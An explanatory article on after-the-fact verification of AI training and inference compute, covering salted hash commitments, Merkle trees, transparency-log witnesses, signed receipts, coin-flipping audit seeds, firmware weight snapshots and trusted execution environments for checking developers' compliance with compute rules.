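# After-the-fact verification of AI compute from hashed logs

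## Why AI compute might be checked after the fact

After-the-fact verification of AI compute is a proposed method for finding out what work a set of AI chips has done. While a job runs, its operator records hashes (short fingerprints of data) of the values the chips produce. Weeks or months later, an inspector can pick some of those hashes and demand the data behind them, along with evidence that the declared job produces those data. The method is meant for checking compliance with rules on large AI training and use, which is difficult because permitted and forbidden work look alike from outside. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Chips are still convenient to inspect because nobody can build the most advanced models without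 a great many of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore ranks computing power among the most promising places to verify what AI developers do.

### Prover, Verifier and covert adversary

Shavit calls the party that runs the chips the Prover. The Prover must show what it did with them, and the Verifier checks its account. Within one country, the Prover is usually a company and the Verifier a regulator, which can impose penalties and already requires firms to keep records such as those of their financial transactions. Under a treaty, the Prover may be a whole state and the Verifier an international body or a rival state. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent. Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles under those treaties because it wanted the same certainty about American missiles.

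The treaty case is much harder. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes as a worst case that the Prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and that the Verifier is another government colluding with its own companies and willing to steal the Prover's models, code and training data. An audit has to catch violations by the Prover without giving the Verifier access to any of these.

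Both authors assume that the Prover is a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to go on looking compliant. Cankaya takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell and puts it as an inequality. Cheating does not pay when

p × C > G,

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain. If exposure would cost a state twenty times what a secret training run would bring it, any chance of detection above one in twenty is enough. This is why the Verifier can work from samples. The cheat has to stay hidden every time, and one bad record gives it away.

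The assumption may not hold for a state that no longer cares how it looks, since it can turn the inspectors away, although Shavit would treat the refusal itself as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. Faults are a harder problem because, as Cankaya points out, a hash mismatch does not show whether the cause was fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. A Prover that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear, but if the Verifier treats every malfunction as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse. The parties would have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, and nobody has yet worked out that procedure for AI.

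### What the chips compute

AI chips are processors that do many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a common model in the past few years, does about 10^15 of these operations a second at 16-bit precision. Large jobs run on thousands of such chips connected by fast links.

A neural network is a series of layers. Its weights are the adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it responds. When the network processes an input, each layer passes a new set of numbers, called activations, to the next. A training step runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, and computes gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. An update rule called the optimizer then adjusts the weights. The operator periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's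 running tallies, so that training can resume from there after a crash. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests, without changing its weights. Activations, gradients and partly trained weights are intermediate results, which the chips produce on the way to a final output.

Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the code, the settings and the data in their original order can therefore rerun the next stretch of training and should get nearly the same weights. Small differences can arise because chips do not always round sums in the same way, and these make checking considerably harder. Shavit calls the settings, data and checkpoints together a training transcript. Two different honest transcripts are very unlikely to produce the same weights, so the weights are evidence of the run that produced them.

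A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits, whether the input is one word or a checkpoint of several terabytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the input gives an entirely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover a large, unpredictable file from its hash, so the Prover can hand over the hash without revealing the original data, called the preimage. It is also infeasible to find a second file with the same hash, so the Prover cannot later swap the original for another file. However, a hash doesn't show that a record is true, because an operator can hash an invented record just as easily, and most of the difficulty of an audit lies in telling true records from invented ones.

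### The rules, and who checks them now

The simplest rule for an audit to test is a ceiling or threshold on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a compute threshold as one of its test cases because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for its danger. The treaty in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also uses a threshold. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set size, and would ban undeclared ones.

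Other rules concern how a developer trains models. Shavit suggests testing what share of the training steps used reinforcement learning (training by reward), whether the training text contained code for cyberattacks, or some combination of such properties with a benchmark score. Cankaya adds rules on use, under which only approved models could run, even inside the company that built them, and nobody could use them for listed purposes such as fraud. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that whichever rule the parties choose, the verifier has much the same task, which is to establish which model, data and code ran and then apply the agreed test. They set aside the question of whether that test makes anyone safer.

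Compute totals alone would probably not be enough. According to Cankaya, the hardest breach to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden task. The total number of operations, or the split between training and inference, reveals almost nothing about such use, so verifiers would need evidence that can distinguish each computation.

Enforcement currently starts from what developers report about themselves. Under the AI Act, a developer adds up its own computing operations and notifies the European Commission. In the United States, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves".

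Calls for limits that outsiders can verify have grown since the summer. In July, an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes that letter as its starting point. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Its November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation with audits and speed limits but rejected a pause. On 30 November the British government asked for checks by independent experts as part of a "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). These plans rely mostly on people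 to do the checking. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) comes closer to an audit of the chips. It proposes that companies report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research and serving customers, and that third parties verify the figures.

### Checking on the chip as the work happens

A more direct approach would put a monitoring device next to the processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-developed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them, sign statements about them and exchange information with guarantee processors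 on other chips. Thousands of guarantee processors could jointly certify that a model took fewer than X operations to train, without disclosing the exact number. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys. It could also be built to blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

Such a device could also enforce rules by stopping a run that passes a limit, or by shutting down the chip altogether if the owner skips a required update.

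Speed is one reason to doubt that AI compute can be checked as it runs. A small processor that outsiders can audit cannot redo 10^15 operations a second, so it must judge the work from the data passing by, at full rate and without delaying them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists minimal impact on the links between chips among its design goals. Cankaya, who proposes monitoring cables instead of chips, avoids these links by default because they carry far more data than a data center's outside connections and tolerate little delay.

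By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Shavit noted that many of them lacked the security features that on-chip logging needs, and governments may be unable to modify or even locate them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the guarantee processor to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation stopped mattering for frontier work. The whole change would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer started in earnest. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when their report appeared, the change would be complete between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

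Distrust between rivals may be the hardest obstacle, because more engineering time might not remove it. Whoever makes a chip can hide something in it. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hardware backdoor by altering only the chemical doping of the silicon, which added no circuitry that an electron microscope could find. Arms control researchers have spent three decades on electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The flexHEG proposal is to use a fully open-source design and a supply chain that all parties monitor. An open design helps an inspector only if the finished chip matches it, and Baker and colleagues still list checking that match as an open research problem.

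Advocates of flexHEGs reasonably object that a later audit finds a violation only after it has happened, and that the threat of punishment won't deter a terrorist group indifferent to it or a state strong enough to withstand it. Petrie and colleagues give these cases as grounds for hardware that blocks the forbidden run. The objection is stronger for AI because, as Shavit concedes, anyone can copy an illegal model's weights undetectably once it exists. A Verifier can reduce the problem by auditing on a rolling basis and setting its alarm at a fraction of the legal limit. This might expose a long run before it ends, but can do little about a violation that takes an afternoon.

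Some versions of flexHEG don't need new silicon. A guarantee processor could replace a server's existing network card or plug into a spare slot, and Scher and Thiergart thought that one such version could be designed and tested in under two years. Security would be weaker, because an attacker can more easily separate an added part from the chip it guards. That may be acceptable against a covert adversary. Petrie and Aarne hold that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is sufficient for verification, and that only binding promises about future use need an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The gap in timing between a retrofitted flexHEG and an after-the-fact audit is therefore smaller than the estimates for new silicon suggest. The after-the-fact audit still has one clear advantage, since the equipment monitoring the chips can be very simple when the difficult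 analysis happens elsewhere and without time pressure.

### Capture, commit, challenge, evaluate

Cankaya summarizes the method as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Suppose a company declares a training run of one million steps and keeps one logged record for each. To stay within 10^25 operations, the run can use an average of at most 10^19 per step. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would take one second per step and just under twelve days for the whole run. Real chips never sustain their full speed, so the run would take longer.

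The first stage, capture, records what the chips do during the run. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware saves snapshots of the weights at random times, so this scheme also depends on the chip's security features. In Cankaya's scheme, devices on the network cables copy the traffic, and the chips need no modification.

The company then commits to the log by giving the Verifier hashes of the data, or a single hash of the entire log, while keeping the data itself. From then on, the record is fixed. If step 612,000 used forbidden data, the company must have either logged it truthfully or entered a false record at the time, before it knew whether anyone would ask about that step.

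The Verifier can issue a challenge weeks or years later. It draws a random value, the audit seed, which determines which of the million records the company must justify. The Verifier has to draw the seed after the log is frozen, or the company could prepare those records carefully and neglect the rest. Replaying all million steps would take as much compute as the original run. Replaying a hundred takes about a ten-thousandth of that, if each record comes with the checkpoint it starts from.

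The company supplies the preimages for the chosen steps to an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. The company trusts some of these computers and the Verifier trusts others, so neither party can cheat the other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar division, with simple verification hardware in ordinary data centers and one mutually verified data center for the confidential computation. In Cankaya's version, each side's machine confirms that the data match the committed hashes, replays the step, and tests the result against the rule. Only the verdict both sides' machines agree on leaves the isolated computers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day replace this setup.

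The consequences of a failed check depend on how it fails. If the company cannot produce data that match a committed hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the data match but the replayed step gives a different result, the declaration may be false or a machine may have erred, and the parties have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the two sides' machines give different results from each other, because the check then produces no verdict. A pass need not be final. As long as the company still holds the data, the Verifier can recheck the same million records with better software, so a cheat has to escape detection by later tools as well as current ones.

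## How hashes, Merkle trees and signed receipts fix the record

### Binding, hiding and salting

A Prover that gives the Verifier a hash of some data in March and the data itself in September has made a commitment. A commitment must be binding, meaning the Prover cannot later reveal different data that matches it, and hiding, meaning the Verifier learns nothing about the data until the Prover reveals it.

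A good hash function provides binding only while it resists attack, which matters for records that must remain reliable for decades.

A bare hash can hide the contents of a large, unpredictable file such as a checkpoint, but many log entries are short and easy to guess. Suppose an entry is the hash of a model's name, and the agreement lists fifty approved models. The Verifier can hash all fifty names and see which one matches the entry. A nine-digit serial number has only a billion possible values, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a working prototype that signs records of AI decisions, and warns that the prototype's hashes do not keep such fields confidential.

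The remedy is to hash a random number along with the data:

c = H(r, x).

The Prover uses a hash function H to compute a commitment c from the record x and a random number r of, say, 256 bits, called the salt. It publishes c and keeps x and r. To open the commitment, it gives x and r to the Verifier, who recomputes the hash. Before then, hashing a list of likely records doesn't help the Verifier find x, because each guess would also need the right r out of 2^256 possibilities.

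Every record needs its own salt. If the Prover used one salt throughout, identical records would have identical commitments, and opening a single record would expose the salt for all the others. The salt should have a fixed length, or someone could shift the boundary between the salt r and the record x and read the same string as a different pair. The Prover has to store the salts as carefully as the data, since it cannot open a commitment whose salt it has lost.

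### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

Commitments to the million steps of the example run would take up 32 megabytes at 32 bytes each, which one Verifier could easily store. But a log of customer requests may have billions of entries, and several bodies may want to confirm that they hold the same log. Storing the commitments and comparing logs are both easier if a single hash stands for the whole log.

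A hash chain is the simplest way to get one. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, writes it as

ℓ_j = H(ℓ_{j−1}, e_j),

where e_j is the j-th entry and ℓ_0 is a string of zeros. Each link depends on every entry before it. If the Prover alters, drops or swaps an entry, that link and all later ones change, and so does the final link that the Verifier holds.

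Chains are clumsy when the Verifier wants to check only one entry. To show that step 612,000 belongs to the chain, the Prover has to supply the link before it and all 388,000 later entries, about 12.4 megabytes if each entry is a 32-byte commitment. A Merkle tree makes the proof far shorter by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of results, and so on up to a single hash called the root. With eight entries it looks like this:

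```
                 root
               /      \
          h1234        h5678
          /   \        /   \
       h12    h34    h56    h78
       / \    / \    / \    / \
      h1 h2  h3 h4  h5 h6  h7 h8
```

The bottom row holds the leaves, which are hashes of the eight salted commitments c1 to c8. Suppose the Verifier holds only the root and asks about record 6. The Prover opens c6 and adds three hashes from elsewhere in the tree: h5, h78 and h1234. The Verifier then works upward:

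1. h6 = H(0, c6)
2. h56 = H(1, h5, h6)
3. h5678 = H(1, h56, h78)
4. root = H(1, h1234, h5678)

If the last value equals the root the Prover committed to, record 6 was in the log. Changing one bit of the record would change h6 and every hash above it. The three extra hashes are siblings of the nodes on the path to the root, and they form an inclusion proof. They reveal nothing about record 5 or the other neighbors, because those are salted too.

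The 0 or 1 at the front of each hash distinguishes a leaf from a higher node. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) requires such markers. Without them, the Prover could join the two hashes under h56 end to end and pass the result off as a logged record. The record's position in the log determines the order of the two hashes in each step, so the proof shows that the record is number 6 and not merely one of the eight.

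Doubling the log adds only one sibling hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves, so a proof for the million-step run needs 20 sibling hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The proof shows that one record is in the log the root commits to, and the Verifier needs to have kept only the 32-byte root to check it.

Building and checking a Merkle tree takes little computation. On an Apple laptop processor, Beshane built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds and checked an inclusion proof in about 4 microseconds. Building time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records, so a tree for a million steps should take about a second. That estimate assumes short records. Hashing terabytes of weights and gradients before building the tree takes much more computation.

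A Merkle tree can also locate where two training runs diverge. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), an auditor retrains the whole model and builds its own tree of checkpoints. If the auditor's root differs from the trainer's, the two compare hashes further down the tree until they find neighboring checkpoints where the earlier hashes match and the later ones do not. With a million checkpoints, this takes about twenty comparisons. A judge then only needs to rerun the training between those two checkpoints to find out who is wrong. A trainer that refuses to supply a hash in time fails the audit. The search works only if honest reruns match bit for bit, because otherwise the roots will differ even when nobody has cheated.

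### Logs that can only grow

A data center's log keeps growing, so the Prover has to publish a new root every hour or day. The Verifier then needs assurance that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries.

Certificate Transparency solved this problem for the web. Browsers use certificates to check that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, but the companies that issue certificates sometimes issue a bad one. The system records certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can spot any it didn't request. Each log is a Merkle tree whose operator regularly signs the current root. Anyone can ask for an inclusion proof for one certificate, or for a consistency proof, which shows that a newer tree extends an older one.

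The eight-leaf tree shows how a consistency proof works. When the log had four entries, its root was h1234. To prove that the eight-entry log begins with the same four, the operator supplies h5678. The Verifier hashes the old root with h5678 and should get the new root. If the old log had six entries, the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The Verifier should get the old root by hashing h1234 with h56, and the new root by combining all three hashes. A proof for a log of a million entries never needs more than 21 hashes.

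Consistency proofs cannot stop an operator from keeping two logs, each growing properly, and showing one to some people and the other to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues concede that an operator can get around their audits this way, and leave the remedy to other work. Kao's chain has the same gap. Kao proves a property called non-equivocation, but it means only that two different histories cannot end in the same final link. An operator with two chains can still show each group a different final link.

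Whether this matters for AI compute depends on who receives the roots. A single Verifier that gets every root directly from the Prover has one version of the log and can hold the Prover to it. With more parties, the Prover could show different versions to different parties. For example, a cloud company could give its customers receipts from a complete log while sending the regulator the root of another log that leaves out some customers' jobs.

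Witnesses defend against such split views. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, a witness signs a log's root only after checking a consistency proof against the roots it has already signed. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets users of a log require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. Suppose there are ten witnesses and a root needs seven signatures. Two conflicting roots would need fourteen signatures between them, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness refuses to do that, so a split view fails unless at least four of the ten are dishonest or compromised.

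A single witness's signature is much weaker evidence. According to a 2022 message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a logging project, it shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, not that none exists. Under a treaty, the parties could serve as one another's witnesses, since a root reveals nothing about the work behind it.

### What goes into a receipt

A record can be any piece of data, but for an audit the parties have to agree on what each record contains. Several recent designs use signed receipts. In Petrie and colleagues' design, guarantee processors would issue receipts for what data each chip processed and how, which would make it possible to trace a finished model back through the work that produced it. The sample receipt below combines fields from published designs and covers one step of the example run.

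| Field | Specimen entry | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Job identifier | Run 7, step 612,000 | Using one receipt to account for two jobs |
| Model commitment | Salted hash of the weights and optimizer state before the step | Swapping in another model during the audit |
| Input commitment | Salted hash of the data batch, code, settings and random seed | Claiming later that harmless data went in |
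| Output commitment | Salted hash of the weights and optimizer state after the step | Changing the result to suit a replay |
| Hardware | 10,000 H100s at site B, with driver version | Blaming a mismatch on some other chip, or declaring more work than the chips could do |
| Time | Start and end of the step | Backdating, or booking the same chips for two jobs at once |
| Previous receipt | Hash of the receipt for step 611,999 | Removing, inserting or reordering receipts unnoticed |
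| Signature | The Prover's signature on all the fields above | Disowning the receipt, or forging one in the Prover's name |

The model and output commitments also tie neighboring steps together. The receipt for step 612,001 should repeat the output commitment of step 612,000 as its model commitment, so that each step starts where the last one ended. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking outsourced training, builds this in by having the training provider commit to one ordered series of checkpoints, each of which ends one interval and starts the next.

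Other designs add more fields. *EigenAI* (2026), which covers inference, has the customer sign a request that names the software container, the type of chip, the driver and the random seed, because a later rerun needs all of them. The operator's receipt holds hashes of the request and the output, a model identifier and a pointer to the encrypted data. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model once and sends each answer with a commitment to the scores used to select each token (a word or piece of a word). Storing those scores takes about a kilobyte per token, even for the largest open-source models.

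Kao's design fixes the size of the record. Each field is a hash of the same length, and a signature covers them all. Kao's experience with clinical and pharmaceutical work suggests that eight to twelve fields are usually enough. Twelve 32-byte fields take 384 bytes, whether the job was a one-line question or a training step over terabytes of data. Because the size is fixed, a record's length doesn't reveal what kind of job it describes, and the storage and computing time each record needs are predictable. The prototype produced a signed record in 28.4 microseconds on one processor core, though Kao tested it only on synthetic events.

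Kao's fields are plain hashes, which don't hide a guessable entry unless the designer includes a salt in the data. The proof that a record cannot fit two different events also holds only if different events always differ in at least one field. If a receipt leaves out a chatbot's hidden instructions, for example, a permitted use and a forbidden one could have the same receipt.

Some fields in a record are only as reliable as whoever supplies them. Beshane's system accepts whatever model name and time the caller gives it, and a Prover can slow its own clock. A Verifier that receives each hash as the work happens can record the arrival time itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* by letting both parties time the same hashes. The Verifier also has to get the key for checking signatures through a separate channel,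 because a forger can attach a matching key to a forged signature.

Receipts can also be lost in a crash. If a system confirms a job before saving the record, a power cut in between leaves no evidence of the job, and a Prover could use that as an excuse for a missing receipt. Beshane measured how much saving the record first slows the system down. When the prototype held records in memory, it handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it wrote each record to disk first, it handled about 240 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. That delay matters little for a training step that lasts a second, but a busy chatbot service would probably have to save its receipts in batches.

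### Choosing receipts by public lottery

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, October 2026) combines receipts and audits in a proposal that would let owners of idle graphics cards sell inference to strangers. Before a job starts, an intermediary called the gateway signs an envelope that fixes the model's hash, the software versions, the price, the deadline and a salted hash of the input. The envelope also specifies the future round of public random numbers that will determine whether the job is audited. When the work is done, the card's owner and the gateway both sign a receipt and enter it in an append-only log.

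The random value for that round comes out only after the deadline for logging receipts. Anyone can then compute

H(label, H(R), ρ) / 2^256,

where R is the receipt, ρ the random value, and the label a fixed piece of text that keeps this use of the hash separate from others. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that behaves like a random draw. If it is smaller than the published audit rate, the job gets an audit. At a rate of 0.001, that happens to about one job in a thousand.

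Because everyone can repeat the calculation, the gateway cannot secretly exempt a friend or target a rival. Losing an unwelcome receipt does not help either, since a job without a receipt goes to a dispute process and is not treated as unselected.

Lin and Zhang cite BeeNet, a live network, as an early example. Its operator says that both sides sign receipts containing only hashes. The operator still runs the audits itself, and Lin and Zhang leave the public lottery to a later stage of their plan. All 32 requests in their own trial succeeded, but this doesn't show whether the lottery would catch a cheat.

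### Commit, freeze, then draw

The parties draw the audit seed only after the Prover has committed to the log, so that the Prover cannot know in advance which records will be checked. The log has to stay frozen after the draw, or the Prover could correct the selected entries before they are checked. The frozen root has to come with the number of records, so that both parties agree on what the seed will select from.

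If the seed is a hash of the root, the audit needs no outside source of randomness, but the Prover can compute the seed as soon as the log is complete, before it commits to the root. Suppose 1,000 of the million records are false and the audit will check 3,200. By the calculation of Cankaya and colleagues, a fair draw catches at least one false record about 96 percent of the time. The Prover could change one salt, recompute the root, see which records the new seed selects, and repeat until the sample missed every false record. With a 4 percent chance of success per try, it would need about 25 tries, which a computer can finish in moments.

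Su and colleagues avoid this by mixing in a value that does not exist yet when the Prover commits:

seed = H("audit", root of the final model, root of the checkpoints, later random value).

The later value can come from a public source of random numbers or from a new block on a blockchain. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests a similar approach for arms control, in which a state limits its deployed missiles and periodically shows empty silos to satellites. The state would make a cryptographically protected declaration, and public random numbers would determine which silos it shows.

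Two rival governments may not trust any public source. They can make the seed themselves with a protocol that Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, devised for a divorced couple who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. One of them commits to a number, the other guesses whether it is odd or even, and the first then reveals it. Laur (2008), in *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping*, gives a version in which each party contributes a random bit. With 256-bit numbers in place of single bits, it could supply an audit seed as follows:

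1. The Prover sends the root and the number of records, which freezes the log.
2. The Verifier picks a random number a and a salt r, and sends c = H(r, a).
3. The Prover picks a random number b and sends it openly.
4. The Verifier reveals a and r, and the Prover checks them against c.
5. Both compute the seed, a XOR b.

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so 1011 XOR 0110 is 1101. The result is random if one party picks its number at random and the other picks without knowing that number. The commitment c is hiding, so the Prover cannot adapt b to a, and binding, so the Verifier cannot change a after seeing b. Hashing the seed with 1, 2, 3 and so on then gives as many record numbers as the audit needs.

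Step 4 is the weak point because the Verifier learns the seed before the Prover does. If the Verifier wanted a different sample, perhaps one that includes steps with valuable secrets, it could claim a computer failure. Swapping the roles would be worse, because a Prover that saw the seed first could stop whenever the sample included a false record, and every restart would give it another of its 25 tries. In the protocol Cankaya and colleagues use to fill in random fields in network traffic, both parties commit to their numbers before either reveals one, but one party may still see the other's number and refuse to reveal its own.

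Laur's guarantee therefore covers only parties that do not stop early. Blum relies on a judge who can force an unwilling party to finish. Rival states have no such judge, so they would have to agree on penalties in advance. For example, a Prover that did not answer by the deadline could fail the audit, and a Verifier that did not reveal its number could lose that round of challenges.

### An unchanged record can still be false

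Suppose a Prover trains a forbidden model but logs the work as an approved run, with invented weights and data. The signatures are valid, every inclusion proof leads to the right root, and the witnesses find nothing wrong with the log. These checks pass because the cryptography shows only that the record hasn't changed since the Prover wrote it. Beshane stresses that a signature proves that a trusted key signed a statement, not that a model ran. An earlier version of the system was advertised as having zero-knowledge proofs, but its prototype contained only a dummy proof circuit, which Beshane removed.

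Leaving a job out may be easier than inventing one. If the Prover numbers only the jobs it chooses to log, a secret job leaves no gap in the numbers and no broken link in the chain. A Prover could also smuggle in extra computation through inputs that are supposedly training data, which Petrie and colleagues list as an open problem. The receipt would be accurate and its input commitment would match, but it would not show how much computing went into making the data.

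Arms control researchers have met the same limit. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a state commit at the outset to a complete list of its military sites and assets, then reveal the list in stages as diplomacy advances. The paper applies the idea to North Korea and pairs it with inspections to establish whether the list is correct and complete. An auditor of AI compute can test the logged steps by replaying them, but to find missing steps it needs evidence, taken from the chips or cables, that the Prover could not leave out.

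## Recording the evidence on the chip, in software or on the network

A log written only by the Prover can be consistent and still false, so an audit needs at least one record from equipment the Prover cannot secretly control. This is hard to arrange because the Prover owns the building, the chips and most of the software on them. Researchers have proposed getting such a record from the chips' firmware, from security features built into many processors, or from devices on the data center's cables. Any of these can be backed up by testing what the machines hold in memory.

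### Weight snapshots taken by firmware

Shavit proposed using a chip's firmware to record pieces of a model during training. Firmware is the code stored on a device that runs its basic functions, underneath any program the owner installs. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the operator splits the weights into shards of millions or billions of values and puts one on each chip. Every training step updates the shards, so a chip in a training run always holds part of the latest version of the model.

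A snapshot has four steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It sends a copy of the shard to the ordinary processor that manages the chip, which saves the copy in the Prover's own storage.
3. It hashes the shard, borrowing the AI chip's computing power to do this quickly.
4. It writes the hash to a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can change. Alternatively, it signs the hash with the chip's private key, sends it to a server the Verifier trusts, and keeps the chip frozen until the server confirms receipt.

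The Verifier can later choose any hash and demand the shard it was computed from, along with a transcript of the training that produced that shard. A single shard is enough to test the transcript, because there are far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards even when every value is rounded to one bit.

Chips have to take snapshots at random times because a Prover that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot and restore the real ones afterwards. Shavit's worked example uses an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. Ten thousand chips would then take about 1,000 snapshots a day, and about 70 percent of the chips would take at least one during a twelve-day run. Chips in a training run work in step, so one frozen chip may hold up all the others. If each snapshot stopped the whole cluster for a second, the cluster would lose about 17 minutes a day, or 1.2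 percent of its time. Shavit would therefore keep snapshots as rare as the audit allows.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs keep in different parts of memory. If it relies on the Prover to name the region, the Prover can name one that holds something harmless. Shavit suggests logging the named region together with a copy of the compiled code on the chip. Inspectors could later match that code to the Prover's source code and work out where it puts the weights. Under a stricter arrangement, a server trusted by the Verifier would check and sign all code before the chip runs it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps. Both versions require analyzing the Prover's code, and a company that considers its code a trade secret may not allow that without further protection.

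Telling training apart from other work is harder still. Scientists use the same chips for climate models, and no simple test distinguishes that work from training. Inference is less of a problem, since a Verifier could check a snapshot of a deployed model's weights much as it would check a training snapshot. Until someone finds a reliable test for the remaining uses, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging firmware. The audit would then cover only the chips the Prover lets the Verifier monitor, and a forbidden run could take place on the others. Shavit hopes Verifiers could press to monitor a larger share over time.

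A Verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. The chips would run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which would sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. The chips would also have to block a return to older firmware that doesn't take snapshots, and to prove well before an inspection that they had installed the new version. These measures fail if the manufacturer colludes with the Prover and hides code in the firmware that can turn the snapshots off.

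Even firmware that records accurately is open to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common method, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the fake firmware. Designers can make the attack harder by having the chip repeat the check several times.

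Shavit assumes that a Prover with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on physical inspection to find the resulting damage. An inspector visits the data center, or the Prover ships the chip to a neutral site after removing any sensitive storage. The inspector checks that the serial number matches the one the Verifier requested, which also shows that the Prover has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads out the hashes and looks for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism. Only a random sample of chips needs to be inspected. According to Shavit, most attacks leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide. However, a brief change in voltage may not harm the silicon, so tamper-evident packaging may matter more than the condition of the chip itself.

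A firmware update could in principle let chips already in use record the evidence. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each of its AI chips, and that some of these have full access to the chip's memory. But only the manufacturer can issue the update, and it would not work on older chips that lack the necessary security features. Shavit's paper offers a high-level design and leaves the implementation to others.

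### Software records signed by a trusted execution environment

A weight snapshot shows what a chip held at one moment, but not which program put it there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives more direct evidence of which program ran. A TEE is a protected area of a processor whose memory stays encrypted with a key that no software can read, even software with full control of the machine. Newer versions protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers can use them without rewriting their programs.

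Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how such a processor can attest, or prove to someone elsewhere, what it is running:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software that loads and combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement.
2. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the Prover cannot reuse an old report.
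3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. Its signing key traces back to a secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the measurement with the hash of the software it has approved.

Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own signing key and report. The protected virtual machine on the ordinary processor fetches this report, opens an encrypted channel to the H100, and can send the H100's report to the Verifier together with its own.

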